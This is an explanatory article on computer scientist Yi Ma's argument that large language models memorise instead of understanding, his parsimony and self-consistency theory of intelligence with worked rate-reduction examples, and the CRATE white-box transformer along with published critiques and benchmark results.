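# Yi Ma on large language models, AGI and the principles of intelligence

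## Yi Ma and his case against claims of AGI

Yi Ma (马毅) is a computer scientist at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) who works on the mathematics of machine learning. He argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, memorise text without understanding it. He also argues that no amount of added knowledge will turn them into artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Ma thinks the field has misdescribed what it has built so far, but he does not rule out machine intelligence. He has spent about eight years on a mathematical theory of what intelligence is and how to build it.

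According to his HKU profile, Ma studied automation and applied mathematics at Tsinghua University and received his doctorate from UC Berkeley in 2000. He taught at the University of Illinois, managed the visual computing group at Microsoft Research Asia, served as an executive dean at ShanghaiTech University and joined the Berkeley faculty in 2018. He became known for his work on sparse and low-rank data, meaning data that look large but can be reproduced from a few ingredients. A 2009 paper on face recognition, written with John Wright and others, treated a new photograph of a face as a combination of a few stored photographs of the same person. Ma came to Hong Kong in January 2023 as director of the Musketeers Foundation Institute of Data Science, a post that HKU (2023) said would run to the end of 2027. Since July 2024 he has also been the first director of the School of Computing and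 Data Science, and his professorial title is Chair of Artificial Intelligence. The HKU profile still lists a Berkeley professorship, but in *The scientist on a mission to nurture AI talent in Hong Kong* (2024), a newspaper interview, Ma said he had given up his tenure there. He has also founded a company, which gives him a commercial interest in the field.

Ma set out his case at length in *The Mathematical Foundations of Intelligence*, an interview about his textbook, *Learning Deep Representations of Data Distributions*. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released the interview in December 2025. His argument depends on what language models do when they learn.

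### Neural networks, language models and compression

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Data enter as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by its own weights, adds up the results, applies a simple step such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights. A program compares the network's output with the output its developers want, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error, changes them all slightly, and repeats this a very large number of times. Nobody chooses the final weights by hand and few of them have an obvious meaning, which is why people call these networks black boxes.

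The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the type of network behind today's language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token its own list of numbers. For each token, an attention layer calculates how relevant the earlier tokens are and mixes their lists into that token's list in those proportions. In the sentence "The cup slid off the table because it was crooked", a large share of the list for "table" can be mixed into the list for "it". A small dense network then changes each token's list separately. A large model repeats these two steps dozens of times, then assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

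A large language model is a transformer trained on a very large amount of text to make those probabilities accurate. For each token, the training penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some test, such as reaching the right answer to a mathematics problem.

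The same penalty explains the link with compression. If the logarithm is to base 2, −log *p* is the number of bits an ideal code would use to store the token. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in 1,024 takes ten. A model that predicts a text well can therefore store it in few bits, so training a model to predict is the same as training it to compress.

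Ma uses "compression" in a more geometric sense, to mean finding the few ways in which data vary. A photograph of a cup on a turntable may hold a million pixel values, but if only the angle changes between photographs, a single number is enough to identify each one. Such data have low-dimensional structure, and Ma uses "compression", "denoising" and "dimension reduction" as different names for the search for it. Finding the structure makes it possible to predict the next photograph, and Ma sees such prediction as the purpose of memory.

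### Language as a code

Ma starts with the origin of language. Animals and people build a memory of the outside world from sight, touch and movement, and use it to predict what will happen. AI researchers now call such a memory a world model. Language came much later, as a code for the part of that memory that people can share, which Ma thinks is small. People can't put much of what they know through their senses into words, and he points out that only a small fraction of the brain handles language, while most of it deals with vision and movement. His interviewer compared this to an idea in Max Bennett's book *A Brief History of Intelligence*, in which words are pointers to simulations that speaker and listener each run in their own heads. In this view, the word "cup" works because the listener already knows what it is like to pick one up.

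A language model starts with text, which its training treats as a raw signal, much as a vision network treats pixels. The training extracts correlations and low-dimensional structure from the text. Ma accepts this process, which he believes is how brains get knowledge from sensory data. He objects to applying it to language, which is already the product of such a process, and then taking the result for understanding. "We pretend that is understanding," he told Machine Learning Street Talk. As he sees it, nothing in the mechanism requires the model to understand the text it reproduces.

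Ma says a system memorises when it learns the distribution of its data, finds a good representation of that distribution and generates new data from it. This is broader than what most people would take the word to mean, which is storing a text and reciting it. A model that writes a sentence nobody has ever written still memorises in Ma's sense, so evidence that its output is original does not refute his claim. He applies the same idea to reasoning. Developers now train models on worked solutions and reward them for reasoning step by step. Ma says he does not know whether the models have mastered the logic and grasped why each step has to follow, or are emulating the way people set out a solution.

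He makes the same complaint about computer vision, the field he started in. Software can rebuild a scene from photographs as a cloud of points, or generate a convincing video, and show it from any angle. But Ma says it does not understand that the scene contains the hand, cup or apple a person would see there. People handle space easily. Someone who hears "go through the door, turn right, and once you are outside head south" switches within one sentence from their own viewpoint to the layout of the building and then to something like a map. As evidence that AI lacks this ability, Ma cited *Eyes Wide Shut*, a test of models that take both images and text. By his account, most of them did worse than random guessing on simple questions about what was to the left of what, or how many objects there were, and only the GPT and Gemini models did slightly better than chance. He dated the test to about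 a year before the interview, so it covers models that several newer generations have since replaced.

The premise of this part of Ma's argument can also support his opponents' view. If language is a code for knowledge of the world, then regularities in text partly reflect regularities in the world, and a program that predicts text well enough may have to recover some of them. How much a learner can recover from the code without the senses that produced it is an empirical question. Neither the origin of language nor the fact that the training method was first suited to pixels answers it.

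### Why more knowledge does not make intelligence general

Ma's objection to claims of AGI would stand even if language models understood a good deal. It rests on his distinction between knowledge, which is whatever a system has learned so far, and intelligence, which is the ability to correct and extend that knowledge.

He gives the example of a learner who has seen four kinds of apple when there are five. The learner may remember those four well, but studying them further won't reveal the fifth. The learner can improve its memory by continuing to make predictions, comparing each one with what it senses, and using any difference to correct what it remembers. A cat that misjudges a catch corrects itself after a single mistake, without using an instrument to measure the error. Ma traces this idea, which became his principle of self-consistency, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in the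 1940s founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

Ma argues against claims of AGI on the grounds that every body of knowledge has limits. A scientific theory, for example, must be open to being proved false by observation, and even a very good one holds only within some range and to some accuracy. A system that had memorised everything people know would therefore still fail when it met something unlike anything it had stored. The ability to revise knowledge, which is what Ma means by intelligence, does carry over to new situations. Because this ability is general wherever it exists, the word "general" in "general intelligence" is redundant. Ma says that anyone who hopes to reach generality by accumulating knowledge is confusing knowledge with intelligence.

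Ma's conclusion follows from his definition. But most people who talk about AGI define it by whether a system can do the tasks that people do. A company that announces AGI on those grounds could agree with Ma about every test result and disagree only about what "AGI" means. His argument is stronger against the narrower claim that training on enough text will by itself produce a system that can cope with whatever is new.

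It is also unclear how the distinction applies to current systems. A language model's weights stay fixed between rounds of training, which fits Ma's picture of a finished store of knowledge. Yet a model can use a new fact given earlier in the same conversation. An agent built on one can run code, read the error message and try again, and developers retrain models on the results of such attempts. These are all loops of prediction and correction of some kind. I think Ma's case against AGI, as it applies to current systems, depends on whether these loops amount to a system revising its own memory or to engineers revising it.

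### Four stages of intelligence

Ma's book sorts the ways of gaining and revising knowledge into four stages. In the first, evolution, a species gains knowledge of its surroundings and stores it in DNA, and random mutation and natural selection revise it. This takes enormous amounts of time and resources. In the second, animals with brains and senses can learn within a single lifetime and correct themselves as they go. In the third, people use language to pool what they have learned and hand it down. Ma places traditional Chinese and Indian medicine at this stage, along with early knowledge of the weather and the planets. People arrived at this knowledge by trial, error and accident, and much of it was useful. The fourth stage is science, in which people propose axioms and hypotheses, deduce what follows from them and test the results.

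All four extract whatever is predictable in the world and record it, but they differ in where they keep the record and how they update it. Ma sees a break before the last one, which he puts at roughly 3,000 years ago. Until then people had compressed what they observed, but then they began to form ideas that observation could not have given them. For example, a child who has learned to count to 500 realises at some point that the numbers never end. Geometry assumes that parallel lines never meet, though nobody can follow two lines for ever to check. Ma calls this ability abstraction and says nobody knows what happened in the human brain to make it possible.

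Today's AI is related to several of these stages. Language models learn from text produced in the third and fourth. In Ma's view, the learning inside a model forms empirical memory, as in the second. He compares how the industry finds its designs to the first. Many groups try things without a guiding principle, a few designs succeed by luck, and everyone else adopts them. His examples of these designs include the transformer and two earlier image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet. When students ask him what stage AI has reached, he answers that it resembles the early forms of life.

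The comparison with natural selection is a fair criticism of waste, but it is weak evidence of limits. Natural selection produced brains, and Ma grants that it makes progress. He also believes that the surviving designs must have captured something right, and with his own networks, of which CRATE is the best known, he tries to derive it from a principle. The analogy therefore supports his theory more than it supports his claim that language models do not understand.

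Ma sometimes reserves the phrase "true artificial intelligence" for the fourth stage, which he says the researchers who launched the field in 1956 had in mind. He thinks the past decade of work has mostly reproduced the formation of memory.

### What he leaves open

Ma states firmly that language models form memories by the same mechanism as empirical learning, and that a store of knowledge never becomes general. He is much more guarded about understanding. When Machine Learning Street Talk's host asked whether something like a language model could ever reason abstractly, Ma said that a conclusive answer would first require knowing what understanding adds to memorising, which he called a big question that the scientific community has yet to answer.

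Ma suspects that abstraction is more than compression, and he wants someone to define the difference mathematically. He points to the example of Alan Turing, who in the 1930s precisely defined what a machine can compute, which made it possible to prove that no machine can solve some problems. He also mentions P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most people expect the answer to be no, but the question still had to be stated exactly and still has to be settled. Ma wants the same for abstraction and compression, whichever answer turns out to be right: "If we believe there's no difference, prove it."

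Ma offers one guess about the answer, using an analogy with raindrops on pavement. The drops are separate spots at first, but once they are dense enough, the whole surface is suddenly wet. Similarly, once a learner has enough examples, it may become more efficient to remember one continuous surface than many separate points. Ma says that abstraction may have something to do with this switch, but that he does not know.

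Ma believes that scientists can discover the mechanism behind abstraction and reproduce it in machines, though for now they have little idea what it is. They can inspect a finished theorem, but not the process that created it. But if nobody knows how brains come to reason abstractly, it is hard to be sure that training on text and worked solutions has not produced some version of the same mechanism.

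### Hype and danger

Most of Ma's comments on the dangers of AI concern people's ignorance of how it works. He warns that influential black boxes get exploited, and that poor understanding feeds both hype and fear. In the interview he recalled that "cybernetics" and "artificial intelligence" had each become a bad word for a time, cybernetics after people had misused the term. The HKU Bulletin (2023) listed security, privacy and the generation of fake information among the problems his institute at HKU was set up to address.

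Ma's Machine Learning Street Talk interview does not cover regulation or existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. His views on memorisation do not commit him to a position on either topic.

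## The theory: parsimony and self-consistency

Ma's theory describes how a system can build a memory of the world from what it senses and then correct that memory. He set it out in *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence* (2022), written with Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist at Berkeley, and Heung-Yeung Shum, a computer scientist who had worked with Ma at Microsoft Research Asia. They proposed two principles that they believe govern any intelligent system, natural or artificial. The first, parsimony, is about what to learn. A system should find the low-dimensional structure in its observations and store it in a compact, organised form. Self-consistency is about how to learn, and requires the system to keep checking whether it can regenerate what it observed from what it stored. This is a position paper, and most of the technical support for it is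 in other work by Ma and his students.

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) develops the mathematics of the theory. Ma is one of its four authors. The book is a revised and retitled version of the textbook he discussed with Machine Learning Street Talk. Its subtitle, *A Mathematical Theory of Memory*, is more modest than the 2022 claim to explain intelligence.

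### Why the theory starts from low dimensions

In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. Ten consecutive terms make a point in a ten-dimensional space, but the first two terms determine the other eight, so every such point lies on the same two-dimensional plane, and a learner who finds that plane has found the rule. Buchanan and colleagues extend this to any predictable sequence. If each value depends on the previous *d* values, long stretches of the sequence lie on a surface with at most *d* dimensions, which may be curved. Physical laws have the same effect because their equations constrain quantities that could otherwise vary freely.

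Ma and colleagues conclude that intelligence would be impossible without low-dimensional structure, since new observations would have nothing in common with old ones. This is a good argument that a learner needs such structure, but it doesn't show how hard the structure is to find, because a surface with few dimensions can still be folded in very complicated ways.

A learner also has only a finite number of observations, and many surfaces can pass through them. Eight points in a row could come from a line, from a plane that contains the line, or from eight isolated spots. The learner can't choose among them by volume, because all three have zero volume in three-dimensional space.

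Entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of the average number of bits needed to record an outcome, does no better. For continuous quantities, it is minus infinity whenever the data occupy fewer dimensions than the surrounding space, so the line and the plane both have an entropy of minus infinity. If the learner instead treats the eight points as separate outcomes, the entropy is three bits whether the points are evenly spaced or clustered. Ma told Machine Learning Street Talk that this example had troubled him a lot.

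His solution comes from Shannon's later work on lossy coding, which allows a small error ε. The learner covers the data with balls of radius ε, numbers the balls, and stores each point as the number of the ball it falls in. For example, a line one unit long needs about 50 discs of radius 0.01, so six bits are enough to identify a position on it. A square with sides of one unit needs roughly 4,000 discs, or 12 bits. Both now have finite sizes that a learner can compare.

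The answer depends on ε, however. Buchanan and colleagues took 358 noisy samples from two lines and a plane and looked for the grouping that needed the fewest bits. A very small ε put each sample in its own group, which amounts to memorising the data, while a very large one put all the samples in a single group. The method found the correct three groups when ε was close to the noise level. The researchers knew that level because they had made the data, but a learner looking at photographs would not know it. They also know of no rigorous explanation for why the answer changes so sharply between these ranges. When Machine Learning Street Talk's host asked how to set ε, Ma said that it plays more than one role and that his group was still working out what happens.

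### Coding rate and rate reduction

Counting balls is impractical for most shapes, but there is a formula for data that form an oval cloud (a Gaussian distribution) or lie on a flat subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. The coding rate, in bits per point, is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(nε²)) ZZᵀ).

Here *n* is the number of points, *d* is the number of coordinates per point, and ε is the allowed error. Z is a table with one column per point, and Zᵀ is Z with its rows and columns swapped. Their product, ZZᵀ, records how far the points extend along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The determinant, det, measures how much a matrix expands volume.

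The formula comes from dividing the volume of the cloud by the volume of one ball. If each point is blurred by an error of about ε, the volume of the cloud is proportional to √det((ε²/d)I + (1/n)ZZᵀ), and the volume of one ball is proportional to √det((ε²/d)I). The ratio is the approximate number of balls, and its logarithm is the number of bits needed to label each one.

Rate reduction, ΔR, is the coding rate of all the points together minus the average coding rate of the groups. Suppose *d* = 2 and ε² = 0.1, with two points at (1,0) and two at (0,1). For all four points, the multiplier d/(nε²) is 5 and both diagonal entries of ZZᵀ are 2. The matrix inside the determinant therefore has diagonal entries of 11, so its determinant is 121 and the coding rate R is 3.46 bits. If the points are grouped by position, each group has two points, the multiplier is 10, the determinant is 21, and R is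 2.20 bits. ΔR is therefore 1.26 bits. The table below compares this with other arrangements.

| Points | Grouping | R, all points | Average R of groups | ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at (1,0), two at (0,1) | By position | 3.46 | 2.20 | 1.26 |
| Two at (1,0), two at (0,1) | One of each per group | 3.46 | 3.46 | 0 |
| Two at (1,0), two at (0.8,0.6) | By position | 2.92 | 2.20 | 0.72 |
| Four at (1,0) | Two groups of two | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |

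Rate reduction is large when each group is compact and the groups point in different directions. It falls as the directions get closer, and it is zero when the grouping captures no difference between the points. If ε² rises to 10, the allowed error is larger than the distance between the points, and the rate reduction falls from 1.26 bits to 0.006.

The formula that gives 1.26 bits leaves out the storage needed to record which group each point belongs to. With two equal groups, that takes one bit per point, so the net saving is 0.26 bits per point.

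The multiplier is α in the 2022 paper and d/(nε²) in the book. The paper also takes a plain average over the groups, while the book weights each group by its number of points. The two versions agree here because the groups are the same size. All the points are one unit from the origin. Ma and colleagues require this because otherwise a system could raise its score just by making its numbers bigger.

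Real images form curved shapes in the space of possible images, rather than oval clouds. Photographs of a cup on a turntable, for instance, trace a curve. Ma and colleagues therefore use a neural network, the encoder, to turn each image into a shorter list of numbers, its code. They train the encoder to increase rate reduction, which should straighten each class of object into its own flat subspace and set these subspaces at right angles to each other. They can also derive the network's design from the theory, as they did for CRATE.

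Ordinary training for classification tends to squeeze all the codes for a class towards a single point. Such codes are enough to recognise an apple but not to tell one apple from another. Ma and colleagues cite a proof from Ma's group that maximising rate reduction instead spreads the codes for each class almost evenly through its subspace, so they can represent differences between apples.

### Why not the shortest program?

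Ma sees two problems with treating the shortest computer program that produces the data as the ideal of compactness. First, no general procedure can calculate the length of that program, which is called the data's Kolmogorov complexity after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. Second, the program would itself look random, because any pattern left in it would allow further compression. A memory has to be easy to use as well as small, and Ma told Machine Learning Street Talk that "we don't memorize a bunch of random numbers in our brain".

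The first reply rules out Kolmogorov complexity as a practical target, but Ma's replacement, the coding rate, misses some patterns that a short program can capture. For example, a short program can print a million digits of π, yet the digits pass any simple statistical test for randomness. The coding rate depends on the data only through ZZᵀ, which records how pairs of coordinates vary together, so by that measure the digits would be almost incompressible. An encoder can transform the data first and expose more structure, but training still has to find the right transformation.

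Buchanan and colleagues argue that a learner with huge amounts of sensory data can feasibly compute only simple quantities of this kind. This restriction is reasonable for vision, where nearby pixels and similar objects share a lot of statistical structure. It is a bigger drawback in mathematics, where people often want to know the short rule behind complicated data.

### Checking a memory from the inside

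Parsimony alone does not stop a system from throwing away something important. To check for this, Ma adds a second network, the decoder, which tries to regenerate the original image from its code. The full loop has three steps:

x → z → x̂ → ẑ

The encoder turns an image x into a code z, the decoder turns z into a new image x̂, and the encoder turns x̂ into a second code ẑ. The system then compares z with ẑ. Ma and colleagues call this closed-loop transcription.

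They compare codes instead of images for two reasons. First, the usual measures of distance between two collections of images fail, or take too much computation, when the images lie on low-dimensional surfaces. Second, animals can inspect the world only through their senses. On Machine Learning Street Talk, Ma gave the example of a picture frame, which people know to be rectangular without measuring it.

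Rate reduction measures the difference between the original codes and the codes of the regenerated images when each set is treated as a group. Suppose the original codes are two points at (1,0). If the new codes are also at (1,0), the difference is zero, as in the last row of the table. If they are at (0,1), the difference is 1.26 bits.

But matching codes do not guarantee matching images. An encoder that ignored colour would give a red apple and a green apple the same code, and the decoder could turn every red apple green without raising the measured error. Ma and colleagues deal with this by training the two networks against each other. Training adjusts the encoder to increase the difference between the codes, which exposes mistakes, and adjusts the decoder to reduce it. The quantity that one network maximises and the other minimises is

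ΔR(Z) + ΔR(Ẑ) + ΔR(Z, Ẑ).

The first two terms measure how well organised each set of codes is, and the third measures the difference between the sets. The method resembles generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, in which one network makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones. In Ma's version, the encoder forms the memory and also acts as the second network.

This works only if the codes have enough dimensions. If the data occupy *k* dimensions, the original and regenerated data together occupy at most 2*k*, so a code with more than 2*k* dimensions can keep them apart. The data must therefore have low-dimensional structure both for a memory to be formed and for it to be checked from the inside.

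Members of Ma's group have proved that the game has the desired solution when the data lie on a mixture of flat subspaces, which is already the shape the encoder is supposed to produce. They have not proved it for curved surfaces in general. Real photographs lie on curved surfaces, so the case for using the method on photographs rests on experiments. In December 2025 Ma told Machine Learning Street Talk that he believed the result held more widely but that "we still don't know".

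Kevin Murphy, a machine-learning researcher who gave the authors detailed comments on the book, raised a related objection through the interviewer. He said that rate reduction must be combined with a test of prediction or reconstruction in the original data. Ma agreed that a system has to decode its memory to check it, and said that engineers who can measure the error in the original data should do so. He wants the internal comparison for systems that have to learn on their own and cannot measure that error. This is a sensible reply, but it means that most current machine learning does not need the internal comparison, because developers have the original data.

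Buchanan and colleagues also point out that the simplest version of the game, which uses no class labels, matches regenerated images to the originals only as whole collections. A picture of one horse could therefore come back as a different horse, so they also require the two codes for each image to agree.

It is less clear how the loop would work in an animal. A computer can feed a generated image back into the encoder, but a brain cannot project an imagined scene onto its own retina. In the interview, Ma described comparing a prediction with a later observation made through the same senses, which is a slightly different loop. Ma and colleagues call many of the resemblances to natural intelligence speculative.

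### Learning new classes without losing old ones

When a neural network learns a new task, it often loses much of what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Ma and colleagues propose to prevent this by adding a condition to the game. While the networks learn a new class, the system decodes its codes for the old classes, encodes the resulting images again, and treats any change in the codes as an error.

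Buchanan and colleagues describe tests of this method on two standard collections of small images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of ten kinds of object, including aeroplanes, horses and ships. The researchers split the ten classes in each collection into five tasks of two classes or ten tasks of one, and trained the networks on one task after another. They used simple four-layer networks for the encoder and decoder.

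After five tasks, the regenerated digits were almost identical to the originals, including 0, 1 and 2, which the networks had learned early. The CIFAR-10 images kept their main shapes and textures. The codes for different classes stayed in clearly separate subspaces, and directions within a subspace corresponded to visible differences, such as different ways of writing a 4. In the ten-task version, the system could still produce recognisable aeroplanes, the first class it had learned, after learning the other nine. The aeroplanes improved noticeably after the system reviewed that class once.

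These results show that the system kept the general appearance of its early classes. The book presents them as pictures, which alone cannot show how much accuracy the system lost or whether another method would have lost less, and refers readers to the group's research papers for measurements. Ma and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2022, calling the system arguably the first self-contained network of fixed size to learn this way without catastrophic forgetting. Ten classes of small images are a modest test of that claim. The researchers also decided when one class ended and the next began. Even during the review, when the system did not need class names, it received the images one class at a time.

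In a separate experiment, the group removed the labels and treated each CIFAR-10 image, together with altered copies of it, as its own class. Images of the same kind of object still tended to have similar codes. This is better evidence that the method can find categories without labels.

The experiments are a small working example of what Ma means by intelligence as opposed to knowledge. Buchanan and colleagues express the distinction as an equation in which intelligence is the rate at which knowledge changes. They intend the equation symbolically, and "knowledge" in it covers everything from an animal's memory to science. The system in the experiments changes its memory as new data arrive and uses its own check to limit the damage, but engineers still choose the data, the training objective and when to review.

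### Wiener, Shannon and what is new

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that most of the theory's ingredients are old. Shannon founded information theory in 1948 and later developed the theory of coding with an allowed error. Ma had used the coding-rate formula since 2007 to sort data into groups, including the regions of a photograph. Rate reduction is also a form of information gain, which machine-learning researchers were using in the 1980s. In 1995 Geoffrey Hinton and others proposed training a network that recognises data together with one that generates them.

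The larger plan, including the correction of errors by feedback, comes from Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948). The 1961 edition added a chapter on learning through games. In most of Wiener's games the learner faced an opponent or the outside world, whereas Ma and colleagues put the game inside the learner. They also took the phrase "white box" from Wiener. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Wiener identified many of the parts of an intelligent system but had no method for combining them and no good way to handle curved, nonlinear structure. They believe deep networks now provide a good way to handle such structure, and they would even call the past decade of AI a renaissance of cybernetics.

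Ma and colleagues say their contribution is to restate the two principles in a form that a computer can measure and optimise. The claim has substance because they use the same quantity to organise the codes, detect errors in the loop and protect old memories, tasks that earlier researchers had usually treated as separate problems.

The mathematics is less tidy in practice. Ma and colleagues criticise other methods for relying on rough approximations. But Buchanan and colleagues note that the determinants in their own method take a lot of computation for large batches, and that an ordinary distance between codes can replace some of them. Ma told Machine Learning Street Talk that rate reduction is unlike objectives that people build by adding terms with different weights, yet the experiments on learning new classes add such weights, one for the new class and one for the old ones. These are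 normal engineering compromises, but they weaken the claim that everything follows from two principles.

The claim that the principles apply to all intelligence is weaker still. Ma and colleagues suggest that the same kind of loop may operate in brains, spinal circuits and DNA. A description broad enough to fit all of these may not rule out much, yet Ma himself holds that a scientific theory must be one that observation could prove false. The theory's more specific predictions, such as how well networks derived from it should perform, are easier to test.

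### Abstraction remains unexplained

In 2022, Ma and colleagues wrote that the mechanisms behind symbolic and logical reasoning "remain elusive", but they suggested a possible route to such reasoning. Each subspace corresponds to one category, so a system that has seen many faces might form separate concepts for eyes and mouths. It could then learn a network of relations between its concepts and check that network with the same kind of loop. They thought any further principle would come from the need for intelligent agents to communicate and would have to explain how different agents come to share concepts.

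This route might explain how continuous sensations become discrete symbols, but not how someone arrives at the idea of infinity or why a proof has to be right. By 2026, Buchanan and colleagues had limited the theory to memory and knowledge gained from observation, and left abstraction and deductive reasoning as open problems for the book's final chapter.

The theory cannot show that language models are incapable of abstraction, because it does not define abstraction or provide a way to measure it. Ma's case for that claim depends on his separate argument about how the models learn.

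## CRATE: a transformer derived from the theory

One way to test Ma's theory is to build networks from it. Many algorithms improve a score in steps, each time making the small change to the data that raises the score fastest. Ma's group designs networks in which each layer carries out one such step, using a score from the theory. The group calls these networks white-box because each part of a layer has a stated purpose. Turning an algorithm's steps into layers is known as unrolling, and goes back at least to work by Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun in 2010.

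Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, used this method to derive CRATE, short for Coding RATE Transformer. Ma is the senior member of the team. An earlier network from his group, ReduNet, optimized rate reduction directly, and its layers resembled those of ResNet. In a longer version of the paper, subtitled *Compression Is All There Is?*, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ReduNet did not perform competitively on large real-world datasets. For CRATE, they changed the objective so that the layers would resemble a transformer's.

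### The objective

In the earlier examples of rate reduction, each point was a whole image. In CRATE each point is a token, and the network works on all the tokens of one image or text together. An image token is a small square patch of the picture. CRATE's objective, sparse rate reduction, is to make this quantity as large as possible:

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

Z now has one column per token, and the first term, R(Z), is the coding rate of all the tokens together.

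The second term, Rᶜ(Z), measures how compactly the tokens fit a set of *K* flat subspaces. Each subspace has a matrix Uₖ whose columns span it, so UₖᵀZ gives the tokens' coordinates within that subspace. Rᶜ(Z) is the sum of the coding rates of these *K* sets of coordinates.

The last term counts the non-zero numbers in Z, and λ is a weight the designer chooses. Yu and colleagues added this term because rate reduction stays the same when all the points rotate together. Penalising non-zero numbers favours the rotation in which each token uses only a few coordinates, which makes the code easier to store.

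### The compression step

The first half of a CRATE layer is meant to lower Rᶜ. The exact way to do this is to subtract from Z a small multiple, κ, of the gradient

β Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ (I + β(UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ))⁻¹,

where β depends on the allowed error, the number of tokens and the dimension of the subspaces. Within each subspace, this is roughly the part of a token that the other tokens fail to predict. Subtracting it removes what is peculiar to one token and keeps what many tokens share.

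Suppose one subspace is a single direction, β is 1 and κ is 0.5. If the squares of the tokens' values along that direction sum to 0.5, the step multiplies each value by 0.67. If they sum to only 0.1, it multiplies each value by 0.55. The step therefore shrinks the tokens' values faster along directions they use less.

The matrix inverse in the formula takes a lot of computation, so Yu and colleagues replace it with I − β(UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ), which is accurate only when the second part is small. That part compares every token with every other token. They pass the comparisons through softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights that add up to one, so that each token draws mainly on tokens from its own subspace. The finished layer also leaves out a factor that would shrink every token. Apart from a constant multiplier on the sum, the result is

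Z + Σₖ Uₖ(UₖᵀZ) softmax((UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ)).

This is very close to the attention layer of a transformer, which runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. A standard head compares "queries" with "keys" and mixes "values", using a separate matrix to produce each. CRATE has one head for each subspace, and each head uses a single matrix, Uₖ, to produce all three.

### The sparsifying step

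The second half of the layer replaces the transformer's small dense network. In principle it should raise R(Z) while reducing the number of non-zero entries in Z. Raising R(Z) directly would require another matrix inverse, so Yu and colleagues keep it about the same and only increase sparsity. They use a matrix D, called a dictionary, whose columns are patterns at nearly right angles to each other, and try to rebuild each token from a few of them.

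Counting non-zero entries makes for a hard optimisation problem. Yu and colleagues penalise the total size of the entries instead, require the entries to be positive or zero, and take one step of a standard algorithm called ISTA:

Z_new = ReLU(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ)

The second term reduces the error in rebuilding the tokens, and η sets the step size. The third term subtracts a small amount from every entry, and ReLU then replaces negative entries with zero.

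The theory determines the form of these calculations but not the numbers in Uₖ and D. Each layer has its own matrices, and backpropagation, the usual training method, sets their values. For image recognition, Yu and colleagues trained CRATE with the standard penalty for predicting wrong labels. This penalty did not directly reward sparse rate reduction, so they had to check whether the trained layers improved it.

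### Do the layers improve the objective?

Yu and colleagues passed 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, through a trained CRATE and measured Rᶜ and the share of non-zero entries at each layer. Both decreased through most of the network, although the share of non-zero entries rose at the last layer. An untrained CRATE did much worse on both measures, and more training improved both. Yu and colleagues concluded that the layers do what they were designed to do.

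Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a problem in the derivation. All three work in the HKU school that Ma directs, but none of them co-authored the CRATE papers and Ma did not co-author theirs. They ran random data through 12 untrained attention layers, without the sparsifying steps, and found that every layer raised Rᶜ instead of lowering it.

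The coding rate goes up because the step leaves out a factor that would have shrunk the tokens. In the example with a single direction, omitting this factor changes the multipliers from 0.67 and 0.55 to 1.25 and 1.05, if softmax is ignored. The step still favours the direction that the tokens use more, but it enlarges both.

Hu and colleagues then reversed the sign of the attention term, so that the step lowers Rᶜ as intended. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.9% for the network exactly as derived to 81.5%. The CRATE that Yu and colleagues actually used reached 86.7%. Each of its attention layers has an extra output matrix that is learned without constraint and is not part of the derivation.

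The evidence on the full objective is also mixed. In untrained networks, the objective improved over about the first nine layers and got worse over the last three. Training made it worse at nearly every layer, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Yu and colleagues. The two teams used different images, and Yu and colleagues reported Rᶜ and sparsity separately, without R(Z), so the results don't strictly contradict each other. A fall in R(Z) during training could explain both sets of results.

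Hu and colleagues still found the objective useful. Among trained CRATE variants of the same width, it predicted the gap between performance on training images and on new images better than the other measures they tried, with a rank correlation of 0.445 on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding it to the training loss raised CRATE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 slightly, from 86.67% to 86.79%. They say their tests were too small to settle whether sparse rate reduction is the right principle for designing such networks.

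### Accuracy and scale

The natural comparison for CRATE is the vision transformer (ViT), a standard transformer that takes image patches as tokens. Yu and colleagues trained CRATE on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet and compared the share of images each network labelled correctly.

| Network | Weights (millions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7 |
| CRATE-Small | 13.1 | 69.2 |
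| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8 |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5 |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4 |

CRATE-Base came within two points of a ViT of about the same size. CRATE-Large has more than three times as many weights as CRATE-Base but scored only half a point higher, still slightly below a ViT with less than a tenth as many weights as CRATE-Large. After further training on smaller datasets, CRATE-Base roughly matched ViT-Small on flowers (88.7% against 88.5%) and scored lower on pets (85.3% against 88.6%).

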